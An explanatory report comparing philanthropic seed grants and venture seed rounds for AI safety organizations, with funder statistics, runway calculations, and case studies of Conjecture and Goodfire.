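# Venture seed rounds and philanthropic seed grants for AI safety startups

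## How seed grants and seed equity rounds work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. Universities and large AI companies employ many of its researchers, but small independent organizations, most of them nonprofits, do a good part of the work. Some do interpretability research, which explains a model's behavior by examining its internal computations. Others, called evaluators, test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behavior, often before release. A new organization has to pay salaries and computing bills long before it has many results to show.

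Founders of an AI safety startup can raise their first substantial funding in two main ways. A seed grant is the first substantial donation to a new organization. The donor gives it for a stated purpose and receives neither ownership nor repayment. A seed round is the first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, in a new company. The buyers hope to sell those shares for many times what they paid. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so choosing between the two usually means choosing a legal form too, though nonprofits can charge customers and some grantmakers give money to companies.

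Either kind of funder can influence what an organization does next. Founders often worry about agenda drift, a shift in the organization's work away from the risks it set out to reduce. *Don't default to nonprofit*, by the staff of the nonprofit donation platform Manifund, argues that nonprofits and companies both tend to drift toward whatever their funding rewards.

### From application to grant

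Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest grantmaker in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff have usually found grantees through their own research, but in 2026 they also invited anyone with a plan to apply. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for "philanthropic founders," people who want to build things that markets will not pay for.

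Staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal that covers their record, skills and plans. The strongest then get a short pitch meeting, and the staff aim to decide and pay soon afterward. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the program lists three sizes of grant:

- Pre-seed funding of $200,000 to $2 million, for 9 to 18 months of testing an idea and building a team.
- Seed funding of $2 million to $20 million, for 18 to 36 months of launching and growing an organization.
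- Scale funding of $20 million to $200 million or more, for established groups and for unusually strong founding teams.

A founder's first substantial donation might be any of these, so "seed grant" covers a very wide range. At the top, Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This was the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The post also describes a faster approval process, in which a typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after their first conversation with him. Other founders probably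 can't expect that speed, because Tsimerman has a Fields Medal and Coefficient Giving chose his case to publicize. Its staff also warn Tailwind applicants that they may not answer every submission.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes grants more slowly and involves more people. SFF organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, through a method called the S-Process. For each applicant, outside evaluators called Recommenders each enter a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

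The method favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two recommendations for PIBBSS, a research organization now called Principles of Intelligence: $12,000 from the six evaluators on the main track and $1,002,000 from the three on a track concerned with freedom. SFF pledged $994,000 of the total as a match, one dollar for each dollar that PIBBSS could raise elsewhere by June 30, 2026. Across the whole round, about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million depended on such matches, so grantees could not count on receiving the full amount.

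An S-Process round takes six to eight months. For the 2026 main round, applications closed on April 22, and Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) staff planned to announce recommendations in September and pay by the end of the year. People SFF calls Speculators can approve smaller advances to shorten the wait, and most organizations receive that money within a month of approval. An advance also guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application in the full round.

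Individual awards from SFF are much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. Those on its 2025 list range from $15,950 to about $2 million, and half are under $250,000. Other funders make the smallest grants. Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled gifts from many donors, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will typically give less than $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds, which runs it. On Manifund, individual "regrantors" can commit money on their own judgment, sometimes within days. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's grantmakers, counted 234 Manifund grants worth $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000.

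**Fiscal sponsors.** US donors can deduct gifts to registered charities, but a new project often has no legal entity that can receive donations, and obtaining charitable status may take months. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers donations for the project, normally for a percentage of the money. SFF requires one for independent researchers and for any nonprofit project that is not itself a charity. One sponsor, Ashgro, is listed as the receiving charity for all or part of eight awards in the 2025 list. The sponsor legally holds the money, so any problems it has can also affect the project.

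A donor who pays tax at 37 percent gives up $63 of after-tax income to donate $100, so the tax deduction lets the donor give 59 percent more for the same sacrifice. Manifund's staff accept this figure but argue that growth outweighs the deduction if operating as a company adds ten percentage points to the chance of becoming ten times larger. Their arithmetic is right, since this would raise expected size by about 90 percent. But the ten points are an assumption, and may be generous for a group that publishes research for free.

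A grant agreement states the amount, the purpose and the payment dates, and it usually requires the grantee to report how it spent the money. Nearly all of SFF's 2025 awards were for "general support," which lets the grantee set the budget. But by default, SFF requires grantees to release the resulting intellectual property under open licenses, which many companies would find hard to accept. It allows exceptions, such as for tamper-evident hardware that would work less well if its design were public.

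A grantmaker normally has no vote in the organization and cannot replace its director, so its power comes from deciding whether to renew the grant. Coefficient Giving invites grantees to apply for more whenever the work is going well, even three months into a grant. SFF requires a new application each time, and its evaluators change from round to round, so a past award does not guarantee another. Many grantees therefore apply to several funders at once. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, written by the founders of a new funding database, criticizes the need to answer the same questions on five slightly different forms.

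### From pitch to shares

Founders who want to sell shares in their company pitch directly to investors instead of answering a call for proposals. They pitch to angel investors, who spend their own money, and to venture capital funds, which pool money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. A few partners at each fund decide whether to invest. A small investment can close in days, while a larger one may take months of meetings and checks on the company's finances and contracts. A minority of investors are mission-driven, meaning that they buy equity but also select companies for their expected effect on AI safety.

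The earliest money generally comes through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and receives shares when a later round sets a price. A SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date, and if no later round ever happens, the investor may end up with nothing. Carta's *The State of Seed 2025* (2025) puts the share of pre-seed rounds that use SAFEs at 92 percent. (Carta sells software that startups use to record who owns their shares.)

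The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* offers safety startups $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. The cap is the highest valuation at which the investment can convert into shares. On the standard "post-money" form, the fund is entitled to at least 1 percent of the company ($100,000 divided by $10 million) just before the next round's new shares are issued. If new investors then value the company at $24 million, the fund still gets its 1 percent as a reward for investing earlier, while $100,000 at the new price would buy only about 0.4 percent.

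In a priced round, the two sides begin with a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the deal, and then sign a purchase agreement and several contracts about control. The company creates new shares and sells them, which reduces existing owners' percentages. This is called dilution. If a company with 8.2 million shares issues another 1.8 million, the new investors own 18 percent, and a founder who held half of the company now holds 41 percent. She still has the same number of shares, and the company has more cash.

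*VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians for software companies that raised money in the six months before July 2026.

| Round | Median raised | Median valuation | Median share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |
| Series C | Nearly $40 million | $391 million | Under 10% |
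| Series D | $63 million | $789 million | 8% |

Dilution compounds from round to round. If a company sold the median share at each of these stages, its original owners would keep about 49 percent, before counting any shares set aside for employees.

The sample covers only Carta's customers, and Walker thinks at least half of them are AI companies. The second-quarter *Venture Monitor* (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) covers the wider US market and puts the median seed deal lower, at about $3.0 million. A few very large deals pull the averages far above both medians. Early in 2026, more than 40 percent of all seed and Series A money went into rounds of $100 million or more, according to *Now, 40% of seed and Series A rounds are clearing that bar* (Garfinkle, 2026).

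Seed grants can be as large as venture seed rounds or larger, though they are usually thought of as smaller. The median seed round is $3 million to $4 million, which is near the bottom of Coefficient Giving's $2 million to $20 million range for seed grants. Grants are still smaller for a team whose only realistic donors are SFF or the small funds.

A safety company also needs something to sell. Manifund's examples are interpretability tools, software that monitors AI agents, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The customers are AI developers and businesses that use their models. Goodfire has raised venture capital for interpretability. Much of what investors call AI safety is close to ordinary security software, so a fund can back it without having a view on catastrophic risk.

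A SAFE usually gives its holder no vote until it converts. In a priced round, the lead investor often asks for a seat on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Investors also commonly get regular financial reports, the right to buy into later rounds, and a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or creating a class of shares that ranks above theirs. Investors keep their shares until someone buys them or the company closes, so they cannot end their involvement by declining to renew, as a grantmaker can.

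**Public benefit corporations.** Many AI companies with a social mission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have become public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors some protection if they turn down a profitable but harmful deal. The public gets very little protection, because in Delaware, where most such companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares. Manifund's staff call the form "good but definitely not sufficient."

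PBCs can also receive both kinds of money. Coefficient Giving will consider a grant to a company if the work has a charitable purpose, but it expects to make such grants only to PBCs and warns that they take more time. SFF decides case by case whether to give a company a grant or buy a stake in it. In 2025 it recommended $186,000 for Ulyssean PBC.

After its seed round, a company that does not yet cover its costs will need a Series A, the next priced round, and new investors will want evidence of growth. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) examines 12,249 seed rounds from 2018 to 2025 and concludes that reaching Series A is difficult for the vast majority. Walker also discusses an investor who turned down a founder with $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue and $5 million expected the following year. He does not think the decision was crazy, because a busy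 fund sees many companies on that path, but he says other investors should welcome the opening. Grant renewal is also uncertain, but it does not require a grantee to multiply its income.

### How long the money lasts

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate before its money runs out. It equals cash divided by net monthly spending, which is spending minus income.

A team of five people who each cost $220,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and overheads, spends $1.1 million a year, or about $92,000 a month. A $600,000 grant would last it about 6.5 months. That is roughly the length of one S-Process round, so the team would have to apply for its next grant at about the time the first one arrived. Manifund's staff put the usual gap between fundraising cycles at 3 to 12 months, and at the longer end this team would close before it heard back. One founder of a small safety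 project has described running out of money and giving up while waiting for a decision from the LTFF.

An average LTFF grant of $43,000 would support the same team for two weeks. Grants of that size suit one researcher or a short pilot project. At these costs, Coefficient Giving's minimum seed grant of $200,000 over nine months would pay for little more than one person, and its maximum of $20 million over 36 months would pay for about thirty.

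If the same five people raise a $4 million seed round, it lasts almost 44 months at the same rate of spending, far longer than the small grant. But investors rarely buy shares to keep a company the same size. They may expect it to hire engineers and salespeople quickly, because it has to reach Series A before the money runs out. If the team immediately grows to twelve, it costs $2.64 million a year and the round lasts about 18 months.

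*What Seed Looks Like Now*, from CED, a North Carolina organization that supports entrepreneurs, advises founders to plan for 24 to 30 months to reach profitability or a credible path to it. A $4 million round can support nine people for 24 months. If the twelve-person company earned $60,000 a month from customers, its runway would rise from 18 months to 25, within the recommended range. A research group that gives its results away can't extend its runway with customer revenue, but it also has no board members asking it to make the seven extra hires.

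### Why venture funds need very large successes

Investors push for growth because of how a venture fund makes money. Suppose a $100 million fund buys 20 percent of a startup. Three later rounds dilute that stake by 20 percent, 20 percent and 15 percent. The fund ends up with

20% × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 10.9%

of the company. For this one investment to pay back the whole fund once, someone must buy the company, or the stock market must value it, at $100 million ÷ 0.109, or about $920 million. Venture investors call such an event an exit. With the milder dilution in Walker's table, the figure would still be about $770 million.

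Modest successes alone cannot earn a fund the return its backers expect. For example, a $100 million fund might, ignoring fees, invest $4 million in each of 25 companies and end up with the same 10.9 percent of each. If fifteen fail completely and nine sell for $50 million each, those sales could make the founders rich but would bring the fund only $5.4 million each, or about $49 million in all. The last company would then have to sell for around $470 million just for the backers to get their money back. If they expect three times their money, a common target for a fund that will hold it for a decade, that company would have to be worth about $2.3 billion.

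The invented numbers resemble the real market. The first-quarter *Venture Monitor* (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) reports that the median annual return of North American venture funds started since 2019 is in single digits, and that two exits, those of xAI and the security company Wiz, made up 81.2 percent of all exit value in the quarter. Walker describes venture investing as a search for the few startups that can each return a whole fund's capital, which may look no better at the first meeting than the ones that will fail.

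This is awkward for many safety organizations. The founders of an evaluator with forty staff, loyal customers and a small annual profit might reasonably call it a success. The partners of the fund in the example would see a company that can never be worth $920 million, so they would have good reason to want a bigger product for a bigger market. Donors also make risky bets and expect most to fail. EA Funds, for example, expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and a few to justify the rest. But a donor can count a useful result as a win even if nobody ever pays for it.

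### Who supplies the money

Venture capital is a far larger pool than AI safety grantmaking. US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5 percent of it, leaving $51.4 billion for smaller deals. That is still many times what all AI safety grantmakers expect to give in the full year, but very little of it is available specifically for safety work, because safety companies compete for it with every other kind of software business. Small first checks have also become scarcer. According to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026), startups on its platform raised roughly $3.2 billion through SAFEs and similar notes in the second quarter of 2026, about the same as a year earlier, but the number of agreements fell from 14,825 to about 11,500.

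Philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few grantmakers. The table uses Coefficient Giving's and SFF's own figures. The other figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose compiler cautions that many are best guesses.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | 2026, planned or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million |
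| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $34 million | $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Coefficient Giving's own total covers technical safety, security and programs that train new people for the field. The *Bulletin* adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds and arrives at $400 million for 2025. By the *Bulletin*'s numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the field's grants that year and will supply a little over half in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86 percent of SFF's 2025 money to AI.

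When funding is this concentrated, one donor's misfortune can hurt dozens of organizations at once, as happened in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants that February and gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects within about six months. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees who had hired people expecting the promised money never received it.

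Even grantees that had already been paid could lose the money. Effective Ventures, a UK charity that acted as fiscal sponsor for many projects, had received $26.8 million from FTX. It agreed to return donations and later stopped sponsoring new projects, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK*. Bankruptcy law generally makes a gift easier to claw back than a purchase, because the giver got nothing of equal value in return. FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold those shares to other investors in 2024, and Anthropic kept the money FTX had paid for them.

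Large grants have since become much easier to find, but sources of small grants are less settled. The LTFF has closed, and Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. In *Closing the LTFF*, the LTFF's outgoing lead explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that unusual grants, including some to individuals and companies, created legal trouble for the charity that hosted the fund. A lack of donor interest was not the cause. Most of the LTFF's remaining balance will go out through Lightcone Commons, a new program that uses the S-Process but plans a round about every three months. Its first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and it accepts individuals and companies as well as charities. The Transformative AI Fund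 starts with only about $1 million.

Grantmakers expect far more money soon, most of it from fortunes made in AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes and had announced $130 million in grants by the time the *Bulletin* appeared. It is unclear how much of this will reach AI safety. The $250 million in the table is an estimate, and the foundation's "AI resilience" program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

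Employees of AI companies are the other expected source of funding. The LTFF's outgoing lead writes that some funders are working out how to use billions of dollars from these employees. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Neither source gives a total for what Anthropic's staff have donated so far. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by mid-2026, but until its shares trade freely, its employees will find it hard to turn much of their wealth into grants. Coefficient Giving's staff say they do not know how much money will arrive or when. They are spending faster now partly because new organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use the new money.

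## Conjecture: an alignment company that took investment at the start

Conjecture was a London company that tried to fund alignment research with venture capital and, later, sales of AI products. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, began work in March 2022 with five employees. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released some of the first freely available large language models. Alfour had run a company that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

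### Why the founders chose investors

Leahy, the chief executive, announced the company on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Leahy, 2022), he wrote that a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly while keeping as much freedom as possible to expand its research. He also expected that appealing to many investors would let the founders pick the ones who supported their mission.

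Readers questioned the plan that weekend in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), a question-and-answer thread. The safety researcher Ethan Perez asked why the company needed products when FTX and other donors seemed to have so much money to give. Leahy replied that FTX's fund had not existed when the founders were starting out. He thought other grantmakers were good at small and medium grants but were not generally interested in giving an unproven team with unusual ideas the roughly eight-digit sum it wanted. He had also found that grantmakers attached far more conditions to their money than Silicon Valley investors did.

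Founders usually worry about the opposite. Leahy was defending a deal he had already made, but he also admitted that some of his colleagues had expected investors to be more demanding. He chose venture capital partly because he thought it was the most likely way to "scale to a billion dollars as fast as possible with the most founder control." Within five years, he hoped to be able to turn a billion dollars into many small teams, each testing a different approach to alignment. He said the strategy would have changed if donors had offered $200 million a year. Coefficient Giving now offers seed grants of the size he first wanted.

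Leahy named seven backers:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor
- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher
- Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX

He called this venture capital backing, but all seven backers are individuals. If they invested their own money, they had less need than a venture fund for one company's gains to cover losses on the others.

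The announcement gives no amount. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023), an anonymous assessment of the company, says Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and estimates that they owned about a third of the shares. If the whole $10 million bought that third, the investors valued Conjecture at about $30 million. The amount each investor paid is undisclosed.

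The founders kept a supermajority of the votes and full control of the board. Leahy held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. He said he had been very open with investors about wanting to keep control indefinitely, even if the company went public. This arrangement gave investors little formal power over the research, though they could still refuse to put in more money.

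Founder control does not restrain the founders. A reader asked what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interest if it built an extremely powerful AI system. Leahy answered that no reliable mechanism could bind him to that, but he pointed to his past conduct and pledged to stay in charge.

### Early research

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists three initial research directions: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that would work at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

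The interpretability team worked on polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron in a network to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. In September 2022 the team proposed studying polytopes instead of neurons. Polytopes are regions of a network's internal activity within which the network behaves like a linear function. In December the team tried a second approach, the sparse autoencoder. They mixed known features to make artificial data, then trained a small network to reconstruct the data while penalizing it for using many of its internal units at once. The network recovered the original features.

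Conjecture's best-known conceptual work came from two researchers who shared the pseudonym "janus." They described a language model as a simulator that can produce many different characters depending on the text it receives.

In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) conceded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Polytopes had negligible practical use so far. Experienced researchers had not found the simulator idea helpful, and Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, had not produced the radically different agendas its organizers wanted. The company's leaders decided to run shorter experiments and, because funding was limited, to concentrate on one agenda instead of several.

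Conjecture's leaders also said that fundraising had affected the research. They had given priority to "canonical alignment funders," the established sources of money for safety work, and courting them took far more senior staff time than expected. They had also spent a few months making the research "legible to funders," which slowed it down. This is the most direct evidence that any funder changed Conjecture's research, but those funders shared the company's concern about AI risk and were not ordinary venture investors.

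### Products and cognitive emulation

Leahy had no particular product in mind when he launched the company. He planned to spend the first few months on infrastructure and models, then have largely separate teams try out ideas for subscription software. He said his investors cared more about progress than profitability and would not want him to settle on a main product too early.

By November 2022, Conjecture's leaders wished they had started on products sooner and spent more time raising venture capital. The reason they gave was that safety funders did not have enough money to support their plans for growth. The anonymous critics gave a compatible but more specific account, saying that Conjecture had tried to raise a Series B from investors sympathetic to its mission and turned back to venture capital when the round largely failed.

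Conjecture set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, for its products, and in early 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool. The critics thought Verbalize was no more powerful than free alternatives. They estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products.

In February 2023 the company also announced a new research program, cognitive emulation (CoEm), which aimed to build AI systems with predictable limits on what they could do. *Conjecture: 2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) describes how the team divided a task into small steps modeled on human thinking, combined language models with ordinary software to perform each step reliably, and joined the steps to handle more complex work. Leahy called this an attempt to solve control, meaning that an AI does exactly what people tell it to do. He considered control much easier than making an AI want what people want.

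Leahy traced the change to research results. The first ideas appeared in late summer 2022, after "many months of dead ends" on interpretability and other approaches. But he also called CoEm "the AI businesses actually want to buy," and he wrote that the company, which had 20 people by then, was already using it with its first business customers. He claimed that if a CoEm system could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times without fault, but he gave no test results. Because the safety program and the product were now the same thing, outsiders could no longer easily tell whether the company was choosing its work for safety or commercial reasons.

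Conjecture lost researchers and published less after the move to CoEm. The janus researchers had already left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after the move, including the lead author of the sparse autoencoder work. Conjecture's list of articles has 32 entries from April 2022 through February 2023 and only eight from the following twelve months. Secrecy may explain some of the decline, because the company withheld research by default in case it helped others build dangerous systems. The critics, who called CoEm extremely challenging, complained that the secrecy also made the program hard to evaluate.

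In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for "cognitive software," along with tutorials for a product called Tactics. One tutorial shows how to make a simple text game, and another shows how to copy the browser game Infinite Craft.

Conjecture was still releasing products more than two and a half years after its launch, and $10 million would probably not have lasted that long. The company had at least 22 employees in mid-2023. At the $220,000 per person per year used in the earlier runway example, they would cost $4.8 million a year, and $10 million would last about 25 months, excluding any large computing bills. Conjecture presumably had other income or much lower costs, but its revenue and any later investment are undisclosed.

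### Campaigning for limits on AI

Conjecture's founders at first doubted they could do much to coordinate the companies and researchers working on AI. In their November 2022 retrospective, they wrote that they changed their minds because other safety groups had been more willing to cooperate than they expected. They had also met many machine learning experts who had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment.

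Leahy signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In July Conjecture published recommendations for the British government's new £100 million AI taskforce. In October it proposed a moratorium on developing advanced AI anywhere except at a new international body. Leahy attended the first AI Safety Summit in November. He also worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

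Investors seeking a return had no obvious reason to ask for any of this. A ban on large systems might help a company selling small, predictable ones, but it would be a very indirect way to find customers.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

### The 2023 critique and the company's reply

The anonymous critique appeared under the name Omega in June 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who fund or work in AI safety discuss organizations. It called Conjecture's research low quality, questioned Leahy's trustworthiness and said the company had grown too quickly. It generally recommended working elsewhere and asked funders to hold back until Conjecture dealt with the main concerns it raised.

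The critics also expected Conjecture to need a route to profit before it could raise more money, because as far as they knew, many of its backers had little interest in alignment. If it found a good product, a competitor could copy it using a stronger language model. Conjecture would then have to buy access to such models from the leading AI companies or train its own. The critics thought it would probably end up training larger models, which would add to the competition it had promised to avoid, though they considered this danger much smaller than the one posed by Anthropic. As a safeguard, they suggested transferring the founders' voting power to an outside board if investment passed a set level or very powerful AI seemed close.

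The critics had also heard that Leahy stressed products when he spoke to investors and safety when he spoke to donors. Their sources were confidential, so readers could not check this. One commenter, however, had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce catastrophic risk. The critics then clarified that they were accusing him only of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding his interest in safety. Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profit unless someone shows otherwise.

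Conjecture's leaders called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and noted they had already said so publicly. They objected that the critics had ignored the company's current direction and used confidential discussions from August 2022 with about fifteen people who helped distribute FTX's donations. The critics answered that more than 90 percent of the post came from public information and their own views.

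Conjecture's leaders mostly talked about other companies when they addressed commercial pressure. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, regardless of what the market and investors demanded. That may be true, but it does not explain how Conjecture would protect its own research if it ran short of money. They also did not respond to the proposal for an outside board.

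### Did investors change the agenda?

There is too little evidence to say that investors diverted Conjecture from its original aims, and some evidence that they did not. The founders had voting control, and neither the company nor its critics described an investor asking for a change in the research. The critics' main prediction does not seem to have come true, since Conjecture did not become a visible competitor in training the largest models. However, Leahy wrote in 2024 that the company had "built state of the art language models," which outsiders could not easily test because Conjecture did not release its models by default.

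Conjecture's move from interpretability to CoEm looks mostly like an ordinary change of research direction. Its leaders published their disappointment with the early results three months before announcing CoEm, and both programs aimed at the same risks. But the first ideas for CoEm date from the summer when the leaders were struggling to raise money from safety funders. CoEm was also easier to sell than interpretability research, so the need for revenue may have made it more attractive.

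The commercial work is closer to agenda drift. A transcription app and a toolkit for text games do little by themselves to reduce catastrophic risk, and a grant-funded nonprofit would have had less reason to build either. Even here, the cause was probably a shortage of money more than any investor's demand. The founders had planned to sell products from the beginning, and they put more effort into them when safety funders gave less than they had hoped.

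## Goodfire: interpretability research funded by venture capital

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that does interpretability research and sells tools based on it. It raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026, and interpretability has remained its main focus throughout. Conjecture's researchers, by contrast, turned to other work within a year of that company's launch.

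Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued for for-profit alignment companies before starting one himself. He had co-founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting business, and left in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. That December he posted a list of ideas for alignment businesses on LessWrong. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research publication, his main argument was that a company could grow much faster than a nonprofit and draw on a different pool of money. His ideas included attacking customers' models to find weaknesses, auditing them, and monitoring them in use. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend 5 percent or more of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. He thought many of these startups would have to begin with short-term problems, but that this would put them in a good position to work on long-term ones. He also acknowledged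 that most venture-backed companies fail.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, warned in reply that a company that built a product only to pay for safety research might keep moving its best people to the product because its survival depended on sales. Or an evaluator that set out to test the most advanced models might find that far more customers wanted tests of ordinary ones. He thought each step would be easy to justify at the time, and that investors drawn by the product and employees who only wanted to ship it would then make the change hard to reverse. He advised founders to take money only from funders who fully understood and accepted their mission.

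Another reader objected that this advice assumes founders can get money elsewhere. Ho agreed with Hobbhahn that the business model and the choice of investors mattered a lot.

### Three rounds in eighteen months

Ho started Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, in June 2024 with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had helped start Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first round that August and described the company's aim as reducing catastrophic risks while helping people build safer AI. Goodfire reported its later rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

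| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 15, 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Hire engineers and researchers, improve the core technology |
| Series A | April 17, 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Expand research, develop the Ember platform with customers |
| Series B | February 5, 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | No specific use, but priorities include model training, scientific discovery and basic research |

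Goodfire's seed round was less than twice the 2026 median for its stage in Walker's figures, its Series A was about three and a half times the median, and its Series B was six times. Series B investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, so their $150 million bought 11 or 12 percent of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. The founders gave up close to the usual share for a Series B but got far more cash for it. The announcements give no valuations for the first two rounds.

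Goodfire probably wasn't close to running out of money when it raised the Series B. At the earlier examples' $220,000 per person per year, the $50 million from its previous round would pay 100 people for 27 months, and the Series B came less than ten months later. Computing bills could shorten the 27 months considerably, and the company hasn't disclosed its spending or revenue.

Most of the named investors are conventional venture firms. Anthropic, which joined the Series A, was the exception that attracted the most attention. This was its first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. Anthropic's endorsement was worth more to Goodfire than its money, since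 it invested only $1 million, or 2 percent of the round.

Philanthropic donors can now match these sums, at least occasionally. Coefficient Giving's record $160 million grant to Resolution was slightly larger than Goodfire's Series B. But nothing suggests that a donor would have offered Goodfire as much in 2024, when it was two months old.

### From editing models to studying biology

Goodfire's first planned product was a set of tools for finding out why a model behaves as it does and changing that behavior directly. Deng compared this to brain surgery. Developers normally have to rewrite their prompts by trial and error or pay to retrain the model.

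In December 2024 the company released Ember, which let customers do this over the internet with two of Meta's open models. Ember relied on sparse autoencoders, the method Conjecture's team had tested on artificial data two years earlier. Goodfire's researchers used them to break a model's internal activity into features, patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts such as sarcasm or a request for computer code. A customer could search for a feature and turn it up or down. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned down the features for celebrities, and the model could say little about Brad Pitt except that he was "a very interesting character."

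Early partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI models. Haize Labs used Ember to provoke bad behavior by adjusting features instead of searching for the right prompt. The same controls could help someone misuse a model, so Goodfire removed features connected with dangerous or explicit content and let safety researchers apply for access to them.

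According to Contrary Research, Ember cost at most $1.90 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and limited each customer to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the larger model at that limit nonstop for a year would pay about $50,000. Large customers may have negotiated higher limits, but Goodfire would still have needed thousands of customers paying that much to justify a valuation above $1 billion.

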